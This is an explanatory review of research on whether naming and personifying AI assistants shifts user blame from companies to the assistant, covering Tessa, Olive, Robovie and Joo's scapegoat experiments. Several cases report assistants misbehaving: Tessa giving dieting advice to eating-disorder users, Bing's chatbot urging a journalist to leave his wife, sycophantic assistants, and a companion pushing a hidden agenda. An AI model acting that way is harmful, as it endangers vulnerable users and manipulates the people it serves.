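# Gendered and Personified AI Assistants and Whom Users Blame

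## What is a personified assistant, and what does it mean to blame one?

A personified AI assistant is software that its designers have given some human features, such as a name, a voice, a gender, a backstory or the habit of calling itself "I". Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri are familiar examples, and many shops, airlines and charities now run named chatbots. Psychologists, computer scientists and lawyers have studied whether the persona leads people to blame the assistant for wrong or harmful answers, instead of the organisations that built it and offered it to the public.

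Tessa was one such assistant. In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, was closing its helpline and promoting Tessa, a chatbot, as a prevention resource. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled for years with an eating disorder, tried it. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), the replies soon included advice to lose one to two pounds a week, to eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and to keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots, and the charity took Tessa offline within a day.

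Maxwell could have blamed Tessa itself, since the advice appeared under that name. Another candidate is the maker, the company that develops an assistant, though two groups shared that role here. Researchers including Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University, first built Tessa to give only prewritten answers. Cass, a mental health chatbot company, then operated it and in 2022 added a feature that generates new answers. Blame could also fall on NEDA as the deployer, the organisation that offers another party's system to users, or on the programmer or scriptwriter who did the work. Users can be blamed too. *Incident 545*, an entry in the AI Incident Database (a public catalogue of AI failures), lists a headline in which NEDA blames "bad actors".

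NEDA's chief executive said that Cass had never told the charity about the new feature, while Cass's founder said that NEDA's contract covered it. An earlier complaint, from October 2022, concerned a reply that urged a user to swap "unhealthy" snacks for fruit. Cass's founder said that this line came from Tessa's prewritten script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said that the original team never wrote it. NEDA and Cass both apologised. A user who knows none of this history has dealt only with Tessa.

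### The persona and the impression it makes

Personification usually means a designer giving a system the features of a person, such as Tessa's name. Anthropomorphism is the user's tendency to see human qualities in a system, such as opinions or intentions, whether or not anyone designed it to invite this. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They call the designer's part "anthropomorphic design" and give names, voices, faces, emotional language and first-person speech as examples. Gender is another such feature, and voice assistants have often had a female voice by default.

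Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, shows that the apparent source of an assistant's behaviour can differ from the actual one. RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026) collected complaints from customers who had given Olive their date of birth and then heard about its mother, who was supposedly born in the same year. Some thought the machine had lost track of the conversation. Woolworths said that an employee had written the birthday lines several years earlier to connect with customers more personally, and that it had now removed them. In the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026), Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, suggested that an old decision tree probably produced the lines whenever a customer entered something resembling a birthdate. Gal said the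 commercial motive is that customers who feel at ease with a chatbot are more likely to finish a purchase and come back.

So the mother was pure personification, a few lines of copy. One customer wrote that the call was enough to make them "hate Olive and wish her harm". The customer directed this hostility at Olive, and called the assistant "her", even though an employee had written the lines.

People also anthropomorphize things that have not been given human features. Freire and colleagues mention the classic animations in which viewers saw pursuit and fear in the movements of triangles and circles. Users may therefore attribute a mind to software even after a company removes its name and voice, and adding a name and voice may have little effect. Experimenters can vary personification directly but can only measure anthropomorphism, mostly by questionnaire. Because designers tend to supply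 a name, a voice and a chatty manner together, comparing a full persona with a bare text box cannot show which feature caused a difference.

### Seeing a mind in a machine

The questionnaires mostly measure mind perception, which is how much mind people see in something. The standard version comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Visitors to a website judged 13 characters, including an infant, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. In each survey, they compared every possible pair of characters on one question, such as which was more able to feel pain. Across 2,399 completed surveys, the 18 mental capacities formed two clusters, and ratings within each cluster rose and fell together. The first, experience, included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. The second, agency, covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition,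 planning, communication and thought.

Respondents thought that characters high in agency deserved punishment if they caused a death, and that characters high in experience would be more painful to harm. Gray and colleagues concluded that agency is linked to responsibility and experience to rights. However, "morality" and "self-control" are themselves on the agency list, so the link between agency and deserved punishment is partly a result of how agency was defined. Psychologists also disagree on the number of dimensions. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) mentions rival schemes with one, three and five. According to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), the three-part scheme splits agency into planning capacities and cognitive capacities such as self-control.

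Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, proposed that all moral judgment rests on a template of two minds, an intentional agent and a suffering patient. If they are right, people who see an obvious sufferer will tend to look for an agent responsible for the harm, and they might see an assistant with a name and a voice as that agent.

Human traits do not necessarily all affect blame in the same way. Olive's mother and childhood memories suggest that it can feel, which in the 2007 scheme bears on its rights but hardly on its responsibility. Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, hypothesized that a partner who seems to have emotions may also seem to have had a motive, so perceived experience could increase the responsibility people assign to it. They also thought that perceived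 agency could make people less likely to see the machine as the cause when it is unclear who made the mistake, because a clever machine seems unlikely to be at fault. A warmer persona and a more competent one might therefore affect blame differently.

Nass and Moon, writing in the *Journal of Social Issues* in 2000, argued that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly", out of overlearned habit, whatever they believe about the computer's mind. Their best-known example is politeness. Someone who asks "how did I do?" usually gets a kinder answer than a third party asking about them would. *Are People Polite to Computers* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) applied this to computers by having people evaluate a computer either on that same computer or elsewhere. Kinder evaluations on the same computer would mean that people were following a rule of manners. Nass and Moon explicitly rejected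 anthropomorphism as the explanation, and on their account users did not have to think the computer was human or had feelings.

For blame, this would mean that a customer can scold Olive as they would a rude cashier and still sincerely say that Olive has no mind. A study that measured only mind perception would miss this kind of blame. Researchers disagree about how robust the habit is. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) tried to reproduce the politeness effect with robots, but their data did not support it. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) challenges the wider theory that "computers are social actors" (CASA) for the kind of machine on which Nass and Moon's field developed. Neither challenge rules out the idea for software that replies in fluent sentences, but the idea is not settled there either.

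### From a harm to a judgment of blame

Blame is the judgment that someone or something is at fault for a harm. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) sets out the path model, the most detailed account of how people reach this judgment. The paper distinguishes blame from anger and from judgments of wrongness. Anger can be about something that is not an agent, such as the weather. A judgment of wrongness is about an act, and people will defend it by saying only "it's just wrong". Blame is about an agent, and the blamer owes others a reason. The customer who hated Olive was certainly angry, but the post alone does not show that they blamed Olive in this sense.

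On the path model a person works through these questions, usually in this order:

- **Did something happen that violates a norm?** Diet tips for someone with an eating disorder clearly do.
- **Did an agent cause it?** The agent may be a person or a group, so a company qualifies. It must also be able to understand norms and adjust its behaviour to them, which is why people blame infants little or not at all. With no agent in view, people may be sad or angry, but they have nobody to blame.
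- **Did the agent do it intentionally?** The path forks at this point.
- **If so, for what reasons?** Good reasons shrink the blame, and selfish or vengeful ones increase it.
- **If not, should the agent have prevented it, and could it have?** The duty comes from a role or relationship. The capacity includes being able to foresee the harm as well as being able to stop it. Without both, an accident earns no blame.

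Nobody involved with Tessa suggested that anyone wanted to hurt people with eating disorders, so the case falls on the unintentional branch, and the excuses fit that branch fairly well. Fitzsimmons-Craft denied causation by saying that the original version could not "go off the rails". NEDA denied capacity by saying that it did not know about the change. Cass replied that the change was in the contract, which undercuts NEDA's excuse.

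Whether Tessa itself can be blamed depends on the second question. The software produced the words, but it counts as an agent only if the person judging it thinks it could have known better. Personification could affect that judgment. It could also matter later in the path, because a named helper with a counsellor's manner may seem to have a counsellor's duties. These predictions can be drawn from the model, but Malle and colleagues did not test them.

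In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave people stories of harm involving generative AI and asked them yes-or-no questions about each party based on the steps of the model. One question was whether the victim clearly made some causal contribution.

Researchers disagree about the order of the steps. In an earlier chapter, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) used the name "step model" because each component builds on the one before. Asking about intention, for example, makes sense only if an agent caused the event. They later allowed that people take the steps out of order when they already know some of the answers. Theories of motivated blame depart further from the model, holding that people may want to blame someone first and find the causes and intentions afterwards. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, argues that blame and causal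 reasoning revise each other in a loop. If a user who is already furious with Olive then rates Olive as scheming, the rating would look like the source of the blame when it is the result.

Causation is one part of blame, but something can cause harm without being blamed for it. Kawai and colleagues asked people to rate, on separate seven-point scales, whether a partner in a game "was the cause" of a disappointing payout and whether the partner "was responsible" for it. Liability is the legal duty to answer or pay for a harm, and today it falls only on people and organisations. A user could blame Tessa, but any claim for damages would still have to name Cass, NEDA or some other legal person. Nguyen and colleagues use "blame" interchangeably with the legal fault that a jury would assign, whereas Ladak and colleagues ask how far an entity would deserve to be held *morally* responsible, so the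 two studies' figures can't be compared directly.

### Two ways of scoring blame

Two studies that define blame the same way may still measure it differently. Participants may give each party an independent rating, so that all the ratings can rise at once, or they may divide 100 percent of the blame into blame shares, so that one party's share can rise only if another's falls.

In an invented example, a company's assistant gives harmful advice. One group of people judges a plain version of the assistant, and another judges a version with a name and a personality. Both groups rate the company's blame at 6 on a seven-point scale. The first group rates the assistant's blame at 1, and the second rates it at 3. If people instead divided 100 percent of the blame in the same proportions, the company's share would be 6/7 (about 86 percent) with the plain assistant and 6/9 (about 67 percent) with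 the personified one.

| | Plain assistant | Personified assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Company, independent rating | 6 | 6 |
| Assistant, independent rating | 1 | 3 |
| Company, blame share | 86% | 67% |
| Assistant, blame share | 14% | 33% |

The company's share of the blame has fallen by 19 points, although people blame it no less than before. "Personification shifts blame away from companies" would accurately describe the bottom half of the table but not the top half. A difference score, such as the one Kawai and colleagues obtain by subtracting people's rating of themselves from their rating of the partner, behaves more like a share, because the company's lead over the assistant drops from 5 points to 3 while its own rating stays the same.

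Blame can be measured as shares of a total or as independent ratings, and neither measure is the correct one. Shares resemble how a jury apportions fault, so Nguyen and colleagues asked for percentages across the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Independent ratings better show whether people actually blame a company less. The two measures can be hard to tell apart because Ladak and colleagues also use scores from 0 to 100, but they give each entity its own scale, so the scores need not add up to a fixed total.

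Three more terms appear in almost every study of this subject. In a vignette experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read one of several versions of a short story. A difference between the groups shows that the altered detail changed how people judge the story, though not necessarily how they would react if they were harmed themselves. An effect size *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers typically vary, so a *d* of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two measures move together. In the survey by Gray and colleagues, for example, agency and deserved punishment correlated at 0.82. A correlation doesn't show which measure, if either, causes the other.

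## Do a name, a voice and the word "I" make people hear an assistant's output as its own opinion?

A user can interpret Tessa's diet advice in three ways. They may take it as Tessa's own view, as they would a counsellor's remark. They may take it as the charity's view, with Tessa as little more than the name it uses. Or they may take it as a software result that is nobody's view, like the number on a faulty bathroom scale.

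These readings matter because, on the path model, blame needs an agent. Someone who takes the words as the charity's has an agent to blame, and someone who takes them as Tessa's may think they have one. Someone who sees only a computed result has to look past the software to the people who built or chose it. The readings can also mix, as when a company's chatbot apologises in its own name though only the company can make amends.

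In a well-known case from 2023, the journalist Kevin Roose published a long conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing. The chatbot's messages declared love for Roose and urged him to leave his wife. Roose wrote that it had told him "about its dark fantasies", and the word "its" credited the fantasies to the chatbot. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), which analyses conversations between people and chatbots, instead describes Roose and the language model as moving between familiar story patterns, each of which cast the chatbot as a different character. On this account, the fantasies belong to a character in a story that both sides were writing. Most users in the paper's case studies, however, did not experience their own chats as role-play.

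### The machine, the programmer or the company

Researchers use the term source orientation for whom users think they are dealing with, such as the device, the assistant or the company. Early researchers asked more narrowly whether people who are polite to a computer are really being polite to the programmer who wrote its sentences.

Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, ran two experiments to test whether people using a computer have its programmer in mind. In the first, all participants had the same interaction with a computer, but the researchers told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with the software's programmers. The two groups responded differently, though the instruction should have made no difference if users already had the programmer in mind. In the second experiment, the researchers replaced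 the programmer with a "networker", another hypothetical human partner, and the groups again responded differently.

Sundar and Nass concluded that people respond to the computer as an independent source of information. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on an instruction that ordinary users never get. People evidently behave differently by default than when told to think of a programmer, but this does not show whom they would name if asked whose words they had just read. The study also left out the company, since the only alternatives to the computer were individual people.

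Andrea Guzman, a communication researcher at Northern Illinois University, interviewed people who used assistants such as Siri on their phones. In the interviews, published in 2019, most did not think that a human was on the other end. Some felt that they were talking to the phone itself, and heard the voice *of* the machine. Others felt that they were talking to an assistant separate from the phone, a voice *in* the machine. Neither description includes Apple, the company that makes Siri. The second leaves more room for an opinion, because it puts something inside the phone that could have one.

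Guzman's *Ontological Boundaries Between Humans and Computers and the Implications for Human-Machine Communication* drew on interviews with 73 US adults about voice assistants and automated writing software, and found that people distinguish between humans and computers. The second group therefore did not necessarily mistake Siri for a person.

People respond to text chatbots in a similar way. In November 2019, interviewers in the Netherlands had 24 people try out customer-service chatbots, some of them with names such as Nina, Iris and Wout. Two women, aged 67 and 78, thought a human was answering, and the older one attributed the replies to "Police officer Wout". The other 22 decided the replies were automated and said they came from a robot, a program or a computer. Several of them still used the chatbot's name, or said "he" or "she". When asked about this, a 64-year-old man answered,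 "Nina is a computer for me. Computers can have a name too." A name changes how people talk about an assistant, but that is weak evidence of what they believe about it, so the customer who called Olive "her" may not have thought of Olive as a person.

Simone Natale argues that voice assistants work because they "do not require users to decide" whether they are talking to a machine or a person, even though they rely on people's tendency to project an identity onto objects. If Natale is right, many users have no settled view about whose opinion they are hearing until an interviewer or a harm makes them choose one.

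### Mostly a thing, with a little of a person

In late 2018, for *Voice-Based Agents as Personified Things* (2021), Etzrodt and Engesser surveyed 853 students at a large German university, and then 435 of its staff as a check. They randomly assigned each participant to Alexa or the Google Assistant and showed four short videos in which the assistant answered a set question. Participants then rated whether the assistant was, to them, rather like a thing or rather like a person, on a scale from 1 (thing) to 101 (person).

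| Rating | Interpretation | Students | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thing | 31.0% | 32.7% |
| 2–33 | Thing with some traits of a person | 49.4% | 48.3% |
| 34–66 | Mixture of the two | 17.4% | 15.6% |
| 67–100 | Person with some traits of a thing | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 101 | Person | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Etzrodt and Engesser call the assistants "personified things" because about half of the participants chose a rating between 2 and 33. That range includes even people who moved a single point away from "thing". In their statistical model, the typical student rated the Google Assistant about 14 and Alexa about 16, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. "Mostly a thing" seems to fit these ratings at least as well. Participants whose ratings were further from "thing" also tended to be less certain (a correlation of −0.54). Only 2.6 percent of the students and 6.2 percent of the staff answered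 the invitation, so people interested in the technology may be overrepresented.

The best predictors of a more person-like rating were whether the assistant seemed to behave and think like the participant and how attentive it seemed. With these impressions included, the model explained 34 percent of the variation in ratings, compared with 7 percent from the brand of assistant and the participants' own traits and habits. But participants gave all of these ratings in one sitting, and someone who already thinks of Alexa as a bit of a person will probably also report that it thinks a bit like them.

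Etzrodt and Engesser offer a theory of why the word "I" might matter. An assistant that calls itself "I" suggests a self-conscious entity that works by the same rules as its users. An apparent personality suggests that the assistant chose its answer and could have given another, which is close to what the path model requires before people will blame someone. The survey did not test this theory, because it had no version of Alexa that avoided the word "I".

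### Changing only the voice, the wording or the introduction

Cohn and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of a voice and the word "I". More than 2,000 people in the United States received answers from a mock language model that called itself either "I" or "the system", and that answered either in text alone or in text and speech together. When the answers included speech, people saw the system as more human-like and rated its information as more accurate. "I" raised the accuracy ratings and lowered the perceived risk in only one of the contexts tested. A voice therefore seems to affect trust more than a pronoun does, at least with the systems of 2024. The accuracy ratings don't show whether people heard the answers as the system's own opinion, because people can also trust a thermometer without thinking it has opinions.

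A larger change is to tell people what kind of thing a chatbot is. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 US adults with little knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos, or none. The videos were under five minutes long and had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. One presented language models as machines that predict the next word, one as tools for getting things done, and one as companions. The companion video's narrator compared talking to a language model with talking to a close friend "who truly cares about you". Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how capable language models are of 40 things, such as remembering, having intentions and feeling tired.

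People who had watched the companion video rated the chatbot's capacities at 2.76 on average, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. They gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not for bodily capacities such as tiredness. The difference remained when Chen and colleagues dropped the five capacities that the video had mentioned. Seeing more of a mind in the chatbot did not come with more trust, as the companion group trusted its outputs less (4.31) than the group that watched the tool video, which trusted them most (4.77).

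In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants, who also answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious language model called Theta. The companion video again led people to attribute more capacities to language models, but it had no detectable effect on how often they went along with Theta's answer, which was about 75 percent of the time in every group. The only difference in behaviour was that people who had watched the machine video accepted self-contradictory answers 57 percent of the time, against 62 percent for participants overall. The videos introduced language models in general, more bluntly than most product pages would, and Chen and colleagues did not vary a name, a voice or a pronoun.

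*Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the "thinking" text that many chatbots now display before they answer. Each of 234 people described a bad habit and a difficult feeling to a chatbot and received a suggestion for each. One group saw no thinking. The other two groups saw a panel for five seconds with a first-person statement, in which the chatbot promised empathy and support to one group and expert, evidence-based guidance to the other. The researchers used the same prompt to generate the suggestions in all three groups.

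Supportive statements raised the chatbot's score for emotional responsiveness to 49 out of 100, compared with 35 when people saw no thinking, and its warmth from 4.0 to 4.7 out of 7. Expert statements raised the score for understanding and trust from 62 to 72. Ratings of competence did not differ reliably. In their comments, several people compared the supportive chatbot to "a friend", while people who saw the expert version compared it to a "search engine" or "textbook". Both versions spoke as "I", but only the supportive one seemed to express something like a personal view, so what follows the "I" probably matters more than the "I" itself. Cox and colleagues did not test a version with a thinking panel but no "I", which would have settled the point.

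One participant in the supportive group called the output an opinion and complained about it: "I just want simple direct responses, not a pop psych opinion".

Cox and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Göldi and Rietsche (2024), who gave a chatbot a brain icon and had it phrase statements as beliefs ("I believe that the user stated..."). Users of this version felt more strongly that the chatbot behaved as they had expected. The icon and the wording were tested together, so either could be responsible.

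### Whose agenda is it?

Some users come to see a chatbot as having not only opinions but an agenda. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, built a companion called Day and had 22 adults chat with it for a month, about 75 hours in all. The researchers had written a goal for Day into each conversation without telling the participants. One participant said Day had "a mind of its own."

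When Day kept pressing with sentences such as "I want to know more about how that made you feel", participants saw more intention behind its words and sometimes felt pushed. When Day said it was bored and wanted to switch topics, they took this as a deliberate attempt to take over the conversation. Day did have an agenda, which Yun and colleagues had written.

The researchers then interviewed the participants and showed them Day's goals and the profiles the system had built of them. Some participants felt empowered. Others went through what Yun and colleagues call "puppet-string" disenchantment, which looks like a switch from hearing Day to hearing the people behind Day. A study of 22 participants can show that this switch happens, but hardly how common it is. The switch also took a month of conversation and a deliberate disclosure, which customers of a shop's chatbot don't get.

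### Asking for an opinion without believing in one

People often ask chatbots for opinions. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) classified about 68,000 prompts from public collections and another 140,000 that 52 volunteers donated from their own histories, looking for personal questions where the user wanted the chatbot's judgment, such as whether a relationship was right for them. Such questions made up a growing share of the volunteers' personal questions over time. The volunteers underestimated how often they asked them, and many were surprised and unhappy when they saw the count. This casts doubt on any questionnaire in this field, because people who report that they treat a chatbot as a tool may be asking it whether to quit their job.

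Warmer perceptions of AI went along with more of these requests. So a friendly persona might encourage them, although this is only a correlation.

People can ask for a verdict, however, without thinking that the source has views. Cheng and colleagues compare chatbots with the Oracle of Delphi, but also with tarot cards and coin flips, and nobody thinks a coin has opinions. People who flip a coin often learn what they wanted from their own reaction to the result. A chatbot instead gives a specific, confident answer with reasons, which leaves the user less to work out and sounds much more like someone's view.

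In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had language models play both the users and the assistants in 23,400 conversations, then labelled each message for whether its writer treated someone as having a mind. About 34 percent of the simulated users' messages treated the assistant that way. The labelling rule was broad, and many of these messages only asked "What do you think?" or something similar, which people also type out of habit.

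Yan and colleagues instructed some assistants to be sycophantic, that is, to go along with the user and put the user's comfort first. These assistants presented themselves as having a mind far more often than neutral ones did, with statements such as "I think that's smart", but simulated users did not treat them as having a mind any more often. If real users responded the same way, extra first-person opinions from an assistant would do little to convince people that it has opinions. But language models played the users, and the findings depended heavily on which model was used. Giving a user an anxious need for closeness raised the share of messages that treated the assistant as having a mind by 2 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. Yan and colleagues offer their results as hypotheses for studies with people.

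In a simple direct test, researchers would show people the same answer with and without a name, a voice or an "I", and ask whether it expresses the assistant's view, the company's or nobody's. Cohn, Chen, Cox and their colleagues instead asked related questions about accuracy, warmth and mental capacities. The closest item to this is "holding beliefs", one of ten capacities that Chen and colleagues measured in both of their experiments. They grouped it with having thoughts, intentions, free will and self-awareness, and the group averaged about 2.2 on a seven-point scale in 2025. The other five capacities, which included knowing things and reasoning, averaged 5.2.

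On those figures, most people in these samples think that a language model knows a great deal and believes almost nothing. That fits hearing its output as a computed result better than hearing it as a personal opinion. Even the companion video, which talked about caring friends, raised ratings of emotional capacities by only about half a point in the first experiment. This doesn't rule out blame, though. We fault an encyclopedia's editors for an error without supposing that the book believed it, but a user who thinks the assistant itself knows things and can reason might also think that it should have known better.

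The evidence on gender is thinner still. Both assistants in Etzrodt and Engesser's survey had female voices in German, so the researchers could not compare a female assistant with a male one. The participants' own gender made no difference to their ratings. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Cox and colleagues varied the gender of their systems. These studies therefore can't show whether the same sentence sounds more like an opinion in a woman's voice than in a man's.

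## Does giving an assistant a name and a personality move blame from the maker to the assistant?

Even people who doubt that a machine has opinions may blame it when it costs them money. In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues introduced 40 undergraduates, one at a time, to Robovie, a humanoid robot that a hidden researcher controlled from another room. Each meeting lasted about 15 minutes and ended with a game. The student had two minutes to find objects from a list and would win $20 for finding seven. The researchers had made the game easy enough for everyone to win, but Robovie told each student that they had found only five.

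Most students argued, and some accused Robovie of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012). In interviews afterwards, 65 percent held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. On average, they held it less accountable than a person who had done the same thing, but more accountable than a vending machine that failed to give change.

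By then Robovie had shown plenty of personality. Following the script that Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2013) printed in *Coding Manual for the Study*, it shook hands, talked about a long-standing interest in bonsai trees, complimented the student's shoes and apologised for a joke. It also corrected an experimenter who misremembered where the trees came from, which probably made it look reliable. When students disputed the score, its lines included "I'm sorry, but I never make mistakes like that" and "I am the one responsible". Some of the 65 percent may simply have believed these statements.

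Ackerman reports in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* that the students were evenly split between those who saw Robovie as a piece of technology and those who saw it as something between a technology and a human. Half of the students thought Robovie was conscious, but only about 30 percent thought it had emotions.

The interviewers asked students to score the responsibility of Robovie, a human and a vending machine, but not of the laboratory that built the robot or the one running it. They revealed only at the end that a person at a computer had controlled the robot, so the students could not blame that person in their answers. Every student also met a Robovie that made small talk. The experiment therefore shows that many people will blame a sociable robot, but not whether they blame it because it is sociable or whether they blame its makers less.

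### A robot, a company and a man called Jarvis

Most makers are companies, so it is useful to compare how people judge a machine and a company that do the same thing. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 people in the United States a story in which Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was either an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence "which can make its own decisions". The story also varied whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether many people in the area fell seriously ill or stayed healthy.

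Participants judged the act about equally wrong whoever Jarvis was. Their judgments depended most on whether Jarvis knew. They were as willing to say the robot "knew" as to say the employee did, even when they could choose the more cautious "had information". They blamed the company about as much as the employee, and the robot somewhat less.

The gap was clearest when people fell ill. Participants then blamed the robot less than either of the other two versions of Jarvis, and less than a robot whose fertiliser had hurt nobody. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when there are victims, people want to find a human who can answer for the harm, so they hold back from blaming the machine. If so, people might be less likely to scapegoat a robot after a real disaster. But each participant judged only one Jarvis and nobody rated Shill & Co., the robot's owner, so the experiment could not show whether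 blame shifted from the robot to the company. All three versions had the same name, so Stuart and Kneer did not test the effect of naming a robot.

Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021), in *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, varied a robot's personality more directly. A small robot told people about a runaway train with four miners on board. The robot could have diverted the train, which would have killed one other miner, but it did nothing and the four died. In one version the robot gave only the facts. In the other it looked down, its eyes lit up blue, and it said that it felt guilty and ashamed. The researchers showed this online to 108 Americans and 106 Dutch people, then had another 106 people meet the robot in a Dutch laboratory.

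The display of guilt made people see the robot as having much more of a mind. Among the Americans, its average rating rose from 2.7 to 4.1 out of 7 for the capacity to feel, and from 4.0 to 5.1 for the capacity to think and plan. But in the main analyses of all three studies, these ratings did not predict how much people blamed the robot. In the two online studies, though not in the laboratory study, they did predict how much punishment people thought it deserved.

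Lee and colleagues' title is easy to misread, because in both online studies people on average rated the blame the robot deserved for the deaths higher than the punishment it deserved (3.1 against 2.6 for the Americans, 2.6 against 2.2 for the Dutch). Their claim is about what people's perception of a mind in the robot predicted, and even there the direction is unclear. They conclude from the Dutch data that people are more likely to punish a robot that seems unfeeling, but in one analysis of the American data, more perceived feeling went with more punishment. They did not ask about the robot's maker.

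Older experiments on human-like machines also had mixed results. Kawai and colleagues describe one in which people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for a failed task. Stuart and Kneer describe another in which people blamed a humanoid robot about as much as a human for failing to save the larger number of lives, but blamed a mechanical robot and a boxed AI more than the human. A human appearance may therefore lower blame when people expect a plain machine to make the more calculating choice.

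### The scapegoat hypothesis

Critics of human-like design worry mainly that it will help makers escape blame. Freire and colleagues warn that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". Under the heading "The Computer as Scapegoat", *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that software lacks the moral agency that blame requires, so blaming it diverts blame from a person or institution that could properly bear it. This can happen intentionally or accidentally.

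The hypothesis is that giving an assistant a name and a personality makes people blame the assistant more and the maker less. Evidence that they blame the assistant more is not evidence that they blame the maker less. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, likewise defines scapegoating as a reduction in one party's blame as blame shifts to another.

Joo opens with the example of the Stanford Medical Center, which in 2020 included only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians in the first distribution of COVID-19 vaccine. The leadership apologised and blamed the oversight on "very complex algorithms". Protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks", but some also held signs reading "We don't trust them", so the excuse seems to have worked only in part. The leaders could blame the algorithm even though it was not a personified assistant.

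An organisation may also escape extra criticism even if it makes no excuse. In an earlier experiment that Nguyen and colleagues summarise, people who read about an AI committing a moral violation saw more wrongdoing by the AI, but no more by the organisation, programmers or users behind it.

### Tay and Tony

Joo ran three studies. In the first, 180 people each read three of five stories based on real incidents. In one story, a photo app's AI called Mia labels pictures of a user's African American friends as gorillas. After each story, participants rated the AI's mind on five questions and divided the responsibility among four parties. On average they gave 40 percent to the programmer, 35 percent to the company, 17 percent to the government and 8 percent to the AI.

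People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share of the blame. Each extra point on the seven-point mind scale went with almost 4 more percentage points for the AI and about 3 fewer for the company, while the programmer's and the government's shares did not change reliably. This was a correlation, so blaming the AI may have led people to see more of a mind in it.

Study 2 was an experiment with 163 people that used two of the stories, one about vaccine priority and one about censored news. One group read about an AI with no name, and the other read about Tay, "a tall 30-year-old male" who enjoys reading and hiking, likes coffee, has a dog and loves Star Wars. Participants then rated how much each party was at fault, using a separate scale from 1 to 7 for each.

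In Study 3, 101 people read a story about an AI that showed violent videos to children, then again divided 100 percent of the blame. In the story, a mother finds her three-year-old daughter repeatedly watching a cartoon in which an escalator crushes a woman. The earlier stories had shown only the AI acting, so Joo also gave humans roles in this one. A company called Videy planned and funded the AI, a programmer called Hana developed it, and Videy's AI management team made the final decisions together with the algorithm. In the personified version, the AI was Tony, "a fun-loving guy who likes to play guitar", who had "situational awareness and can make intentional decisions".

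| Party | Study 2: fault, 1–7, plain AI | Study 2: fault, 1–7, Tay | Study 3: responsibility, plain AI | Study 3: responsibility, Tony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 11.2% | 11.1% |
| AI management team | not asked | not asked | 31.0% | 30.1% |

Both experiments support the first claim of the scapegoat hypothesis. People found more fault with Tay than with the nameless program, and gave Tony a larger share of the fault than the plain AI. They did not like or trust Tay less, or feel more threatened by it. Joo takes this as a sign that people can fault an AI more without feeling more hostile towards it, but did not measure anger directly.

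### Did people blame the company less?

In Study 2, the average fault rating rose for the company, the programmer and the government when Tay had a personality, but none of these increases was statistically significant. For the company, the *p*-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the persona had no effect, was .08, and researchers usually require less than .05. The safest conclusion is that Tay's personality slightly increased the fault assigned to the AI without reducing the fault assigned to anyone else.

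Joo found that the company's responsibility fell only when participants had to make the shares add up to 100. The fixed total explains only part of this fall. When the Study 2 averages are converted to shares of their total, the company has 30.0 percent of the fault with the plain AI and 29.6 percent with Tay. Its share barely changes because its own rating rose along with the others. If people had divided the points in Study 3 in the same proportions as in Study 2, the company would have lost less than half a point instead of the six it lost.

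People who have to divide up points may trade one party off against another, which they need not do on separate scales. Joo suggests instead that the separate scales made it harder for participants to tell the parties' roles apart, and notes that an earlier study showed a similar mismatch between the two kinds of measure. But Study 3 also used a different story from Study 2, spelled out the humans' jobs, and asked about "responsibility" instead of "fault". Nobody has run the same story with both measures and two versions of the AI, which would show whether the measure is the cause.

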